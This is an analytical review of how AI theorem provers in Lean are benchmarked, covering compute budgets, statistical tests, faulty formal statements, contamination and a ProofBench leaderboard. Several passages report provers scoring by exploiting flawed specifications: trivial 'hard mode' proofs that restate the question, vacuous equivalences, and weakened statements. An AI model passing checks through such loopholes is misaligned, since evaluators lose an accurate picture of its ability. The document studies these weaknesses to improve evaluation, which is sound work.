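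The rows are ordered by the number of problems solved, but this order doesn't rank the provers because their budgets aren't comparable. Some budgets are given in dollars, and others as days of computing on a particular chip, attempts, tool calls or search settings. AlephProver has three rows on the full leaderboard, one for each spending limit.

Ax-Prover, for example, ranks just above Goedel-Prover-V2, with five more problems solved. It made one run per problem, using a general model and many calls to Lean tools. Goedel-Prover-V2 made 184 attempts, with corrections, using a 32-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. A group with its own graphics processors could reasonably prefer a different system from a group that pays for a commercial model. Hilbert's result also depends partly on Goedel-Prover-V2, which it uses to prove smaller claims.

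The number after "pass@" doesn't indicate how many tokens a system uses per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 1,024 attempts average 6,752 tokens each, or about 7 million tokens per problem. Requena and colleagues also list a pass@1 result for Hilbert, with a ceiling of 1.88 billion tokens per problem. One attempt by Hilbert can therefore use about 270 times as many tokens as 1,024 attempts by DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

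Two published percentages can also differ by about a point just because they use different problem totals. Hilbert's 462 solved problems are 68.8% of 672, but Requena and colleagues' main results table lists 70.0%, which is 462 out of 660. The percentages for the other leaderboard systems in that table also fit a 660-problem version of the benchmark.

The board's top score did not change over the following months. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the board's counts in a table with costs at April 2026 prices, and AlephProver still led with 668. With four problems left to solve, the count can barely separate newer systems, but the cost of reaching it still varies widely.

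### Choosing a common unit

Researchers have tried several ways to measure budgets on a common scale. Each leaves something out and so understates the resources that some systems use.

| Unit | What it leaves out | What looks cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Length of an attempt, size of the model, tool use | Agents and large models |
| Output tokens | Size of the model, text the model reads | Large models, and agents that reread long files |
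| Model size × output tokens | Text the model reads, efficiency of the hardware | Small models |
| GPU-days | Speed and price of the chip | Systems on fast chips |
| Dollars | Discounts, subsidies and later price changes | Systems on flat-rate subscriptions |
| Wall-clock time | Number of machines working at once | Systems that run many processes in parallel |

Jiang and colleagues estimate compute by multiplying model size by average output length and number of attempts. With 64 attempts each on FATE's easiest level, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scores 62.7% and Goedel-Prover-V2 scores 48.7%. But DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as Goedel-Prover-V2, so it gets only four attempts when both use the same compute. Its score then falls to 41.0%, below Goedel-Prover-V2's.

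Counting parameters differently would undo the reversal. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. If only those were counted, the budget would allow about 76 attempts instead of four, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would again be ahead with at least 62.7%. Neither count is simply right, because the amount of computation depends mostly on the parameters in use, but the hardware must hold all of them. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues assume eight H200 processors for that purpose. The method also excludes commercial models whose makers do not publish their size.

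Leang and colleagues chose a unit that charges for long contexts. When a language model writes a token, it attends to all the text before it, so each token costs more to produce late in a long text than early in a short one. For a context of m tokens and a output tokens, they define effective token complexity as

ETC(m, a) = ma + a(a + 1) / 2

Leang and colleagues' Pythagoras-Prover makes fresh attempts from a prompt of about 285 tokens, while Goedel-Prover-V2's correction rounds begin with a context of about 8,000 tokens. With 1,024 attempts, Pythagoras-Prover solves 88 PutnamBench problems at an ETC of 1.85 × 10¹¹. Goedel-Prover-V2, with 184 attempts and corrections, solves 86 at an ETC of 1.95 × 10¹¹. Leang and colleagues conclude that fresh attempts match or improve on self-correction at equal ETC.

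Pythagoras-Prover generates more output tokens, the more common measure of computation, than Goedel-Prover-V2. Multiplying out their averages gives about 19 million tokens per problem for Pythagoras-Prover and 12 million for Goedel-Prover-V2. ETC counts only the work of attending to earlier text, so it leaves out much of a model's work on each token, which is the same however long the context is. Leang and colleagues caution that ETC does not measure running time. Their result supports the narrower claim that many fresh starts can reach about the same score as fewer, longer attempts.

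Dollars seem the natural solution, since they can cover models, tools and hardware together. For most systems on the leaderboard, though, somebody has to estimate them. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues' estimates for PutnamBench show how many assumptions this takes:

- **DeepSeek-Prover-V2, about $18 per problem.** They assume that eight processors together produce 2,500 tokens a second, which makes 6.1 processor-hours per problem, at $3 an hour.
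- **Seed-Prover 1.5, about $168.** This is 240 hours on an H20 processor at $0.70 an hour.
- **Hilbert, about $39.** Hilbert uses 24.4 million tokens for each problem it solves. The estimate assigns 64% of them to Gemini, a share taken from tests on a different benchmark, and prices only those. It leaves out the 8.8 million tokens that Goedel-Prover-V2 handles, and the cost of problems that Hilbert fails to solve.
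- **AxProverBase, $12.60.** Requena and colleagues report this as an average over all their test sets, including easy algebra problems that needed about 55,000 tokens each. Its PutnamBench problems averaged 1.4 million tokens, more than any of the other sets, so they probably cost more than $12.60.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues estimate that their own agent, Theo, costs about $5 per problem. They ran it on a $200 Claude subscription and used about $150 of that on 32 problems. A reader with the same subscription might pay the same amount, but at the list price for metered use, the work would have cost $939, or $29 per problem. The $29 figure is the fairer comparison with systems priced by the token, and it is still well below AlephProver's average of $68.

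Output tokens are also a poor substitute for money when comparing agents, because most of an agent's cost can come from rereading cached text. When Theo formalised seven research papers, it wrote about 50 million tokens and reread 14.7 billion from the cache, where the provider stores recent text and charges less for rereading it. On two of those papers, cached text accounted for about 95% of the cost at list prices.

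### A near-tie at very different costs

AxProverBase and Hilbert are the clearest example of systems with similar scores but different token budgets. In Requena and colleagues' results, AxProverBase solves 54.7% of PutnamBench in one run and Hilbert solves 55.9%. AxProverBase can use up to 4.2 million tokens per problem, and Hilbert can use up to 1,880 million, almost 450 times as many.

The "450 times fewer tokens" ratio overstates the difference in what the systems normally use, because it compares ceilings, and a ceiling reflects the problem that uses the most tokens. AxProverBase averages 1.4 million tokens per problem, counting failures. Hilbert averages about 17 times as many, 24.4 million, on the problems it solves. The true ratio is probably higher, since failed problems tend to run until they reach the token limit. Requena and colleagues also report that Hilbert needs a ceiling about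 100 times as high to match AxProverBase's best score. AxProverBase needs fewer tokens in all three comparisons.

Hilbert's score is also uncertain, because the same paper gives its pass@1 as 55.9% in the results and 45.9% in the survey of earlier work. With the lower figure, AxProverBase would be nine points ahead as well as cheaper. The two agents also use different language models, so AxProverBase's lower cost may not come from its design.

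Requena and colleagues plot the share of problems solved against the token ceiling, which is more informative than any of these ratios because readers can compare the systems at their own budget. At a ceiling of one million tokens, AxProverBase solves about 40% of the problems and Hilbert about 15%.

Long and colleagues provide similar data for time. They gave Aristotle and M2F, an agent for formalising mathematical texts, the same 200 CAM-Bench problems with a limit of eight hours each, and checked all results with the same script. Adding up their counts gives the number of problems solved within each shorter limit:

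| Time per problem | M2F | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 102 | 37 |
| 1 hour | 119 | 72 |
| 2 hours | 134 | 98 |
| 4 hours | 142 | 116 |
| 8 hours | 143 | 125 |

The final scores, 143 for M2F and 125 for Aristotle, suggest a moderate advantage for M2F. The table shows that its lead was very large at half an hour and shrank after that. M2F solved only one more problem in the last four hours, while Aristotle solved nine. Equal time does not mean equal computing power, and Zaiwen Wen is an author of both CAM-Bench and M2F, so an independent replication would be useful.

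Curves like these should be the normal way to report results. Testers can draw them without extra runs if they record the resources used on each problem up to the point when the proof was accepted. If the record lists input, cached and output tokens separately, along with the model, the hardware and the time, later readers can apply new prices or choose another unit. The ranking of two systems depends on the budget only if their curves cross, in which case a single score can favor either system, depending on where the tester stopped.

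A curve from one long run can underestimate how well an agent would do with fewer rounds. An agent that expects 50 rounds may use the first ten to explore, but it might work differently if it had only ten. Testing the agent again at two or three fixed limits would show how much this matters.

Even one model's results are hard to compare when its runs use different budgets. On CAM-Bench, GPT-5.4 solved 11.7% of the files under the Pass@32 rules and 44.0% as an agent with Lean tools. But the agent used about 1.96 million tokens per file, while no model used more than 0.70 million under the Pass@32 rules. Long and colleagues warn against treating this as an equal-budget comparison. The gain may come partly from the tools and partly from the extra tokens, and the two scores don't show how much each contributed.

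### When is a difference real?

Even when systems have equal budgets, a small gap between their scores may be due to chance, because another selection of problems of similar difficulty would give somewhat different scores. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard estimate of the range in which a system's success rate on such problems plausibly lies. One year's Putnam competition has 12 problems, ProofBench and each of FATE's two harder levels have 100, and PutnamBench has 672.

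| Problems | Half solved | All but one solved | All solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25–75% | 65–98% | 76–100% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 94.6–99.8% | 96.3–100% |
| 672 | 46–54% | 99.2–99.97% | 99.4–100% |

A system that solves every problem on one year's Putnam could still fail on almost a quarter of similar problems. Theo's result is also uncertain, though less so. Theo solved all 32 problems in a random sample from PutnamBench, from which Soltani Moakhar and colleagues derive a lower bound of 91.3% for the whole benchmark. They name Wilson's method, but its usual two-sided interval starts slightly lower, at 89.3%. Either bound puts Theo far above AxProverBase's 54.7%. Neither bound is enough to establish whether Theo would beat AlephProver, because a system with a true success rate of 95% would solve all 32 problems in a random sample about one time in five.

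Checking whether two such intervals overlap is a crude way to compare systems that took the same test. Some problems are hard for everybody, and that shared difficulty says nothing about which system is better. A paired test removes it. McNemar's test ignores the problems that both systems solved or both failed, and counts those that only the first solved (b) and those that only the second solved (c). If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. When there are many disagreements, the usual 5% standard for significance requires

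(b − c)² / (b + c) > 3.84

M2F and Aristotle differ by nine percentage points on 200 problems. If the results came from two separate sets of 200 problems, the margin of error would be about nine points, and the gap would just miss significance. In the paired test, b − c is 18, so the gap is significant if exactly one system solved the problem in no more than 84 cases. There would be about 89 such cases if the systems' successes were unrelated. Since problems that are hard for one system are usually hard for the other, the real number is probably lower and the gap probably significant. Checking this requires results for each problem, which is a good reason for benchmarks to publish them.

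Sometimes the totals alone show that a difference is not statistically significant. Pythagoras-Prover solved 88 problems and Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86. Even if Pythagoras-Prover solved everything that Goedel-Prover-V2 did and two more, a split that one-sided would be as likely by chance as two coin tosses landing the same way, which happens half the time. With its largest budget, 2,048 attempts, Pythagoras-Prover solved 93, a lead of seven that would be significant only if Goedel-Prover-V2 solved at most one problem that Pythagoras-Prover missed. AxProverBase and Hilbert differ by 1.2 points, or about eight problems, and the margin of error is about five points if the results are treated as separate samples.

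Scores also vary between runs of the same system on the same problems, because language models generate text partly at random. Suppose a prover always solves 60 of 100 problems, never solves 20, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 20. Its expected score is 70, but two runs will typically differ by about three problems. A developer who ran it several times and published the best result could gain a few points without improving the prover. A paired test on one run of each system doesn't show whether the same system would do better if both were run again.

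Repeating the whole test and reporting the spread of scores shows how much the prover's randomness affects the result. Requena and colleagues did this when comparing versions of their agent on 100 PutnamBench problems, running most versions twice and the full system three times. Two or three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, but they can reveal that a result depended on one lucky run. Repetition matters even for someone who cares only about the 672 problems in PutnamBench and not about similar ones, because the prover's randomness is still a source of error even though the selection of problems no longer is.

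These effects leave very little basis for ranking systems near the top of a scale. If one system solves 100 problems out of 100 and another solves 99, their results differ on only one problem, which is no more evidence of a difference than a single coin toss. The second system would have to miss six problems for the paired test to reach the 5% standard, because five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time and six do so about 3% of the time. The top eight entries on ProofBench are within one point of each other, so they are in effect tied.

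A system with a perfect score can still fail on similar problems. A prover that fails on 3% of them has about a 5% chance of solving 100 in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048), so a perfect score on 100 problems is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the prover would leave about 30 lemmas unproved in a project with 1,000 lemmas of the same difficulty.

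## Are the problems correct, and are they new to the system?

A faulty problem, or a proof the model has memorised, affects every run in the same way, so repeating the test does not correct for it. When the leading systems are only a few problems apart, either can determine their ranking.

The Lean version of one miniF2F problem differs from the English version in three ways. The English problem is to find all real numbers x such that √(√(3 − x) − √(x + 1)) > 1/2. The Lean version, which Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Discover and Prove*, omits the outer square root, which changes both the inequality and its solution. It also states the solution, so the prover only has to show that −1 ≤ x < 1 − √31/8. Finally, it requires only half the work, because the prover doesn't have to show that every number in this range satisfies the inequality.

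### How a wrong statement changes the score

A misformalisation is a formal statement that differs in meaning from its informal original. It can make a problem too easy, impossible or simply different.

A problem becomes too easy when its formal statement omits a requirement or adds a helpful assumption. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how the prover Aristotle solved Paul Erdős's problem 124 by proving a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the mistake until the trivial proof appeared. In extreme cases the assumptions contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from them. An early version of one CombiBench problem had this fault, so a prover could solve it without doing any combinatorics.

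An unprovable statement usually lacks an assumption. *h1* (2026) reports an example from Formal Conjectures, a collection of conjectures stated in Lean. The collection's version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns shapes that resemble a sphere, omitted the requirement that the shapes be Hausdorff, meaning that any two points can be separated. Some shapes without this property are counterexamples to the statement, so a system could have disproved it and appeared to settle a famous question.

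These faults affect comparisons differently. No prover can legitimately solve an unprovable problem, so it leaves the ranking unchanged as long as every prover takes the same version of the test. But it does use up budget. When Sosso and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, its failed attempts typically used 17 to 20 million tokens, and its successful ones no more than about 2 million. A problem that is too easy does more harm to the ranking, because it gives a point to provers that could not have solved the intended problem. If a statement is merely different from the intended one, it is hard to predict which provers it will favour.

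### Audits of the mathematics benchmarks

Faults in benchmark problems are common. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, found mistakes in 118 of ProofNet's 371 entries. In each of three passes, they read every statement, searched for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, and ran a prover to see whether its proofs exploited a flaw they had missed.

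Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, corrected more than 300 of miniF2F's 488 Lean statements, of which 16 had been unprovable. They released two new versions. The simplified version keeps the answers in the statements, and the competition version restores the original wording of Olympiad and multiple-choice problems, so the prover often has to find the answer itself. They then gave five provers 32 attempts at each problem in the 244-problem test half:

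| Prover | Original | Simplified version | Competition version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (small model) | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7 billion parameters) | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimina-Prover (distilled, 7 billion) | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT, an earlier Goedel model | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |

The order of the provers is the same in every column, which is some reassurance about old rankings with large gaps. But the corrections lowered some provers' scores almost twice as much as others'. The difference is clearest on a group of 45 test problems whose Lean versions had been far too easy. Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-SFT each proved 33 of the original statements, but after the corrections Kimina-Prover proved 24 and Goedel-Prover-SFT only 13.

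Repairing the unprovable statements, by contrast, raised scores. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved eight of the 13 in the test half once they were provable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues saw the same effect on 20 problems from four benchmarks, each with a machine-checked fault. Two small provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, solved none of the original statements. After corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. On ProofNet, where many faulty statements were too weak, the corrections lowered scores. Because the two effects partly cancel, a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements are correct.

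Ammanamanchi and colleagues also searched for faults automatically, in 13 versions of five benchmarks. Their checkers raised 4,833 warnings, for instance about divisions whose denominator could be zero (Lean defines the result as zero). Many warnings are harmless, and the same problem can appear in several versions, so the total is not a count of errors. The checkers proved a fault in 398 cases, but half of these concern the use of axioms or `sorry` in one benchmark, ProverBench.

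Language models can help find faults that such checkers miss, but they are unreliable judges. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for mismatches between English and Lean, it found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of the mismatches it reported were real. Ospanov and colleagues found that an automated judge was too lenient. It approved 97.5% of one system's translations of miniF2F problems into Lean, while human experts approved 62.7%.

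Experts can also be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise the Lean version of a linear algebra exercise for omitting an assumption they consider necessary, that a vector space is finite-dimensional. The exercise requires only that a certain subspace has a complement, and every subspace has one under the axiom of choice, which Lean includes. The Lean statement is therefore more general than the original but still true.

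Audits of newer benchmarks are scarcer. Lin and colleagues compared the Olympiad problems that miniF2F shares with their MathOlympiadBench and found at least three in miniF2F that were too weak or did not match the English. For PutnamBench, scores provide some evidence that the statements are provable. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent system solved 669 of the 672 problems, so at most three can be unprovable, but we can't tell from this score how many are too easy.

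### The audit of CLEVER

When a system proves that a program is correct, the statement at risk is the specification. CLEVER has 161 such problems, adapted from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Each comes with an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. A system has to complete four tasks:

1. Write a formal specification from the English description.
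2. Prove that this specification is equivalent to the reference.
3. Write a program.
4. Prove that the program satisfies the reference.

Sosso and colleagues gave all four tasks to three agents: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5. The agents had the same Lean tools and one attempt at each task per run. Claude and GPT-5.4 had an hour per attempt, and Kimi, which ran more slowly on a local cluster, had four. An agent could also report that a task was impossible if it gave a rigorous argument and said whether a specification was wrong or the English allowed two readings.

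The researchers combined Claude's reports from several runs into a verdict on each problem and inspected its arguments. They concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were faulty. Thirteen other problems had a sound reference but also another defensible reading. Four problems were impossible to solve because of parts of the file that the agent could not change. Two of these four also belong to the other groups, so the findings affect 95 problems in all. CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted every finding.

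Mistakes in the use of Lean, as opposed to misreadings of the task, affected 48 of the 80 faulty references. The commonest, in 15 problems, was to write "P and Q" where "if P then Q" was meant. Here is a simplified version of one, in which a program receives n and p and must return r, the remainder when 2ⁿ is divided by p:

```lean
def intended (n p r : Nat) : Prop := 0 < p → r = 2 ^ n % p
def written  (n p r : Nat) : Prop := 0 < p ∧ r = 2 ^ n % p
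```

The intended version requires the right remainder whenever p is positive and nothing otherwise. The written version also requires p to be positive, which the program cannot control. No output satisfies the written version when p = 0, so no correct program exists, because a correct program must satisfy the specification on every input.

Missing brackets caused 12 more faults, because Lean grouped the conditions differently than intended. Other references were too weak, including one that let a program answer "YES" to every input. Agents proved many programs correct against faulty references (Claude did so for 34 problems), so a successful proof in CLEVER does not always mean that the program solves the problem.

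One of the infeasible problems would require a proof of the Collatz conjecture, and another depends on whether infinitely many Fibonacci numbers are prime. In a third, the program must return a root of a polynomial as a rational number, but some polynomials, such as x³ + 2, have no rational root. The reference accepted an approximate root, which neither the description nor the examples mentioned. Every specification the agents wrote required an exact root.

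### Why equivalence to one reference is a poor test

CLEVER accepts a specification only if the system proves it equivalent to the reference. This test rejects a faithful specification when the reference is wrong, since the two are then not equivalent. It also rejects a reasonable specification when the English has more than one reasonable meaning and the reference follows a different one. For example, two of the CLEVER problems ask for a filtered list, and the references allow any order while the agents' specifications preserve the order of the input.

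Giving the agents guidelines and examples did not solve this. The researchers later asked Claude to write down every admissible reading of 105 problems on which its guided run had not succeeded. Only 15 of the 290 specifications it produced, on 11 problems, matched the reference.

The test can also accept specifications that it should reject. The theorem to prove has this form, where f is a program, x an input, and P and Q the two specifications:

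∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

In words, a program satisfies P on all inputs exactly when it satisfies Q on all inputs. Suppose P is the faulty specification above and Q is the same with 3ⁿ in place of 2ⁿ. No program satisfies either specification when p = 0, so both sides of the equivalence are false for every program. The equivalence therefore holds, even though the specifications describe different calculations. Claude proved two vacuous equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring a program that provably satisfies each one.

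The choice of criterion has a very large effect on the results:

| Problems completed | Claude Code | Codex | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification judged valid, of 161 | 159 | 150 | 140 |
| Specification proved equivalent to the reference, of 161 | 67 | 60 | 46 |
| All four tasks, official criterion, of 161 | 59 | 56 | 35 |
| Program proved correct against the agent's own valid specification | 96.2% | 90.4% | 75.2% |

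The last row leaves out the four infeasible problems. Claude's first three figures include the extra run with multiple specifications. Without that run, Claude completes 55 problems by the official criterion, one fewer than Codex. By that measure, the benchmark looks hard and the two leaders are nearly level, but if any valid specification counts, it looks nearly solved and Claude is ahead.

Claude's lead in the last row is weak evidence, though, because each agent helped to judge whether its own specifications were valid. An agent that readily reports faults in the reference benefits from this, and GPT-5.4 reported faults in eight references that passed the audit. The researchers inspected Claude's work systematically, but the CLEVER team reviewed only the faults in the benchmark, not the validity of the new specifications. Those faults are better established, because GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose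 reports did not contribute to the verdicts, together identified 77 of the 81 problems with a faulty reference or helper function.

The official result before the audit was one problem out of 161. The *CLEVER Leaderboard* shows six configurations tied at this score, using models such as Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with a limit of 600 seconds. The rise from one to 59 therefore reflects better models, better tools and more time together, and does not show how much each contributed.

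### Statements that give away the answer

Many competition problems ask for a number or a set, but a theorem needs a definite claim, so benchmark writers often put the answer in the statement, as in the miniF2F inequality. The prover then must prove that the answer is correct but doesn't have to find it. Liu, Yin and colleagues call this "easy mode". In "hard mode", the Lean file has one `sorry` for the answer and another for the proof.

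Putting the answer in the statement can also weaken the claim. If the problem is to find the smallest value of an expression and the answer is 5, the Lean version may require only a proof that the value is never below 5, not that it reaches 5. Liu, Yin and colleagues found about 15 errors in miniF2F while preparing a hard version, and eight were of this type.

PutnamBench has tracks with and without the answer, and 340 of the 660 problems in the version they used ask for one. Their system, Discover and Prove, first has a general model, GPT-OSS-120B, solve the problem in English and check its own work. The model inserts its answer into the Lean statement, and Goedel-Prover-V2 then makes up to 32 attempts to prove the result. This allows a comparison of three conditions:

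| Problems solved | PutnamBench (660) | miniF2F (244) | CombiBench (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer given to Goedel-Prover-V2 | 43 | 215 | 10 |
| Answer withheld, general model finds it first | 36 | 201 | 9 |
| Answer withheld, Goedel-Prover-V2 works alone | 23 | 57 | 9 |

On PutnamBench, withholding the answers lowered Goedel-Prover-V2's score by almost half when it worked alone and by about a sixth when the general model helped. On miniF2F, its score without help fell by almost three-quarters. Most of that fall probably came from the unfamiliar format rather than difficulty in finding the answers. The general model got every answer right, and Liu, Yin and colleagues say that provers have no training on statements with two gaps. The fall is much larger than the two to four points between the simplified and competition versions of miniF2F in Ospanov and colleagues' results. Those versions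 differ mainly on Olympiad and multiple-choice problems, while the hard version withholds the answers to nearly 200 of the 244 problems.

On PutnamBench, the general model found 293 of the 340 answers, but the combined system proved only 19 of these problems. The main difficulty, at least for provers of that generation, was the formal proof. Being given the answer could help a stronger prover more, because finding it might be the only difficult part left.

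Hard mode is also harder to grade, because a system can restate the question as its answer and prove it trivially, as in the Riemann hypothesis example from Lean's documentation. Liu, Yin and colleagues often saw such proofs when a model had access to the unfilled answer, and removed them by hand from the results for the prover working alone. To prevent such proofs, *h1* either fixes the answer in advance or requires a value that meets stated mathematical conditions. It excludes problems for which neither method preserves the original question.

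Anyone checking the statements needs to see the answers too. PutnamBench stores each answer as a separate constant, and *claimcheck* (2026), a study of whether formal statements match their informal requirements, puts the answer back into the theorem before assessing it. Without the answer, the theorem would claim only that the solution equals some unspecified constant, and would appear empty.

### Has the system seen the proof before?

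Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data or search results. Many benchmarks use competition problems whose English solutions have been online for years, and some of their Lean proofs are public too. Outsiders can rarely check what a model was trained on. Both models in Discover and Prove, for example, have public weights, but their developers have not released the training data.

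*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) notes that miniF2F, on which recent systems report 100%, is vulnerable to training-data contamination, and lists several partial defences. One is to search the training data for word sequences from the test, which requires access to the data and can miss a translation or paraphrase. Another is to choose test problems whose proofs need lemmas that appear in no training proof. This prevents a prover from copying familiar steps, but only if the developer controls all the training data, including the underlying language model's pretraining data.

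Problems written after a model was trained give the most direct evidence that a system can work without recalling a solution. Maestro, using Claude Opus 5 as its model, proved 34 of 48 research-level theorems in the June 2026 release of the arXivLean benchmark and solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Such tests require that the model's training ended before the problems appeared. Even then, an agent with web access may find a solution published since.

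Comparing scores on old and new problems cannot show how much of the old score came from memory if the two sets differ in difficulty. Maestro solved 99.6% of PutnamBench and 71% of the June theorems, but the June theorems come from research and may be harder. A fair comparison needs old and new problems of similar difficulty, such as those from several years of the same competition.

Private collections of problems, such as those of Ravi and colleagues and Vals AI, prevent ordinary leaks through the web, but a tester who sends the problems to a commercial model also sends them to its provider. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for misformalised statements. People could discover the 80 faults in CLEVER only because that benchmark was public.

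Sosso and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of the agents' specifications, programs and proofs, and provide the originals on request. This lets readers confirm that nobody has altered the files, while keeping the solutions out of training data.

**Reworded problems.** If a model has memorised a particular statement, a changed version should cause trouble. Leang and colleagues built MiniF2F-ALF to test this. GPT-5.5 wrote five variants of each of the 244 test problems, for example by generalising or reformulating them, and the researchers kept the two that differed most from each other. Every prover they tested did worse on the variants, including these three, with 32 attempts per problem:

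| Prover | miniF2F | MiniF2F-ALF | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover, 32 billion parameters | 89.8% | 85.0% | 4.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 88.1% | 83.6% | 4.5 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 4 billion | 86.1% | 83.2% | 2.9 |

The drops are small, so these provers do not depend mainly on the exact wording. However, the drops do not measure memorisation, since a variant can be harder than its original. A variant can even be false, because the researchers checked that the variants were well formed but not that they were provable. Leang and colleagues had also trained Pythagoras-Prover on similarly made variants of other problems, which could have helped it here, but its larger model still lost slightly more than Goedel-Prover-V2.

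Changing only the names in a problem avoids the risk of making it false. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) did this with the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial that builds arithmetic from basic axioms. It replaced names such as `add` and `succ` with increasingly random strings, and gave five models 68 problems at six levels of noise, with five attempts at each. The models had to use the axioms and earlier theorems in the prompt, without Mathlib or powerful tactics.

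All five models took longer when the names were scrambled. Accuracy changed significantly for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Li concludes that the last three kept the same accuracy, but the test can't establish that. GPT-5's p-value was 0.09, so a real decline is still possible.

Renaming shows how much a model relies on familiar names, but such reliance is not necessarily memorisation, because a person who had never seen an exercise would also find it easier if addition were called `add`. A model that does well on the renamed problems may still have recognised ordinary arithmetic from the form of the axioms, although Li found no mention of this in the models' output.

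A benchmark's solutions may exist in one proof language but not in another. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) argues that its agents could not have recalled Lean proofs of its program-verification problems, because none existed before the agents wrote them. The problems do have public proofs in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, so the agents could still have remembered the central idea of a Verus proof, such as a property that holds at every step of a loop, and translated it into Lean.

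Sosso and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 on 16 randomly selected problems, choosing it because its stated knowledge cutoff of September 2024 came before CLEVER appeared in February 2025. It identified seven of the nine faulty references and flagged none of the seven correct ones. This is good evidence that the faults are real and that finding them did not require prior exposure to the benchmark. Even a model that had memorised the references would be more likely to reproduce them than to criticise them.

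The control is much less informative about the scores. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts at a proof of equivalence or correctness, and GPT-5.4 in 52. GPT-5.4 may have benefited from exposure to CLEVER, or it may just be the better model. CLEVER's public files contained complete correctness proofs for only four problems and no equivalence proofs, so there was little to memorise, but familiarity with the style of the references could still have helped. Separating the two explanations would require two models with equal ability and different exposure to CLEVER, and no such pair was available.

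## Do specialised provers still beat general models on the same mathematics problems?

Vals AI's ProofBench leaderboard is the best comparison because it tests both kinds of system on problems that are unlikely to contain errors or appear in training data. Lean experts wrote the problem statements, a second group reviewed them, and the 100 scored problems are private. On October 29, 2026, three general models and one specialised prover, AlephProver, had perfect scores, and the general models cost much less. Aristotle, the only other specialised prover listed, solved 86 problems.

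### The October 2026 results

A general model has 40 turns per problem in which to search Mathlib and run Lean code, with no internet access, and it can submit only one proof. The problems come from textbooks and qualifying exams in fields such as measure theory, algebraic geometry and logic. Vals AI lists 54 entries, including these:

| Entry | Kind | Solved | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
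|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | General | 100% | $0.56 | 5 min 48 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 100% | $0.96 | 5 min 51 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 100% | $2.70 | 7 min 58 s |
| AlephProver | Specialised | 100% | $9.35 | 18 min 28 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General | 99% | $0.23 | 4 min 45 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 99% | $1.71 | 5 min 8 s |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General | 99% | $0.78 | 6 min 20 s |
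| Claude Opus 5 | General | 99% | $1.79 | 9 min 51 s |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | General | 89% | $0.17 | 6 min 58 s |
| Aristotle | Specialised | 86% | Not recorded | Not recorded |

AlephProver costs about 17 times as much per problem as Sonnet 5.5 and about 40 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, which missed one problem. The comparison is approximate because AlephProver is not generally available and its figure is what Logical Intelligence billed Vals AI. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, notes that each model appears once, at a fixed level of reasoning effort. A lower level might cost less and solve fewer problems.

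Aristotle scores higher than 40 of the 52 general models and lower than the other 12. Its three-problem gap to Haiku 5.5 could be luck, but luck is very unlikely to explain its gap to the models with perfect scores, which solved 14 problems that Aristotle missed. If the systems were equally good, all 14 differences would favour the same side only about once in 8,000 tests. Vals AI does not date the Aristotle run, so a newer version might do better.

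Another general model, Claude Fable 5.1, may since have joined the tie. Vals AI's profile of the model, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), includes an unlabelled score of 100% that ranks fourth among 53 models. That ranking would fit ProofBench, where Fable 5.1 was third among the 52 general models in October.

### Who had the easier conditions?

The general models all worked in Vals AI's harness, while AlephProver and Aristotle ran on their makers' own infrastructure. Several other conditions differed as well:

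| | General models | AlephProver | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system returns | One proof body | A whole file | A whole file |
| Web search | Unavailable | Switched off | Used on 60 problems |
| Lean version | 4.25.2 | 4.25.2 | 4.28 |
| Limit per problem | 40 turns | $500 and 24 hours | Not stated |
| Runs of the test | One | Two, with the second reported | One |

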